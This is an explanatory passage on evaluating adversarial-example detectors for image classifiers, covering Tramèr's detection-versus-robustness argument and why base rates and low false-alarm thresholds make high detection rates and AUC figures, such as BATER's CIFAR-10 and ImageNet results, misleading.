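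Tramèr accepts that a detector with surprisingly strong results may be sound. A slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one, although he argues that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. He attributes most inflated claims to testing only against fixed attacks. Under his theorem, detection still has an advantage, because a detector can handle changes twice as large as a classifier can. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

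### The cost of false alarms

Even if a detection rate holds up under adaptive attacks, the detector may not be useful when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million inputs are attacks, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 5% of clean inputs. It flags 900 attacks and 49,950 clean inputs, so only 1.8% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a share π of the inputs are attacks, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

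πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Many studies test detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked images (π = 0.5). In such a test, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only one input in a thousand were an attack, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, BATER's CIFAR-10 results would give 813 real alarms and 9,990 false ones under PGD. Under Restricted-PGD, they would give only two real alarms and the same number of false ones as before. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false-alarm rate, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would reject too many clean inputs to be practical. On the ImageNet images, for example, BATER had an AUC of 0.941 against the Carlini-Wagner attack but caught only 14.6% of the attacked images at 1% false alarms.
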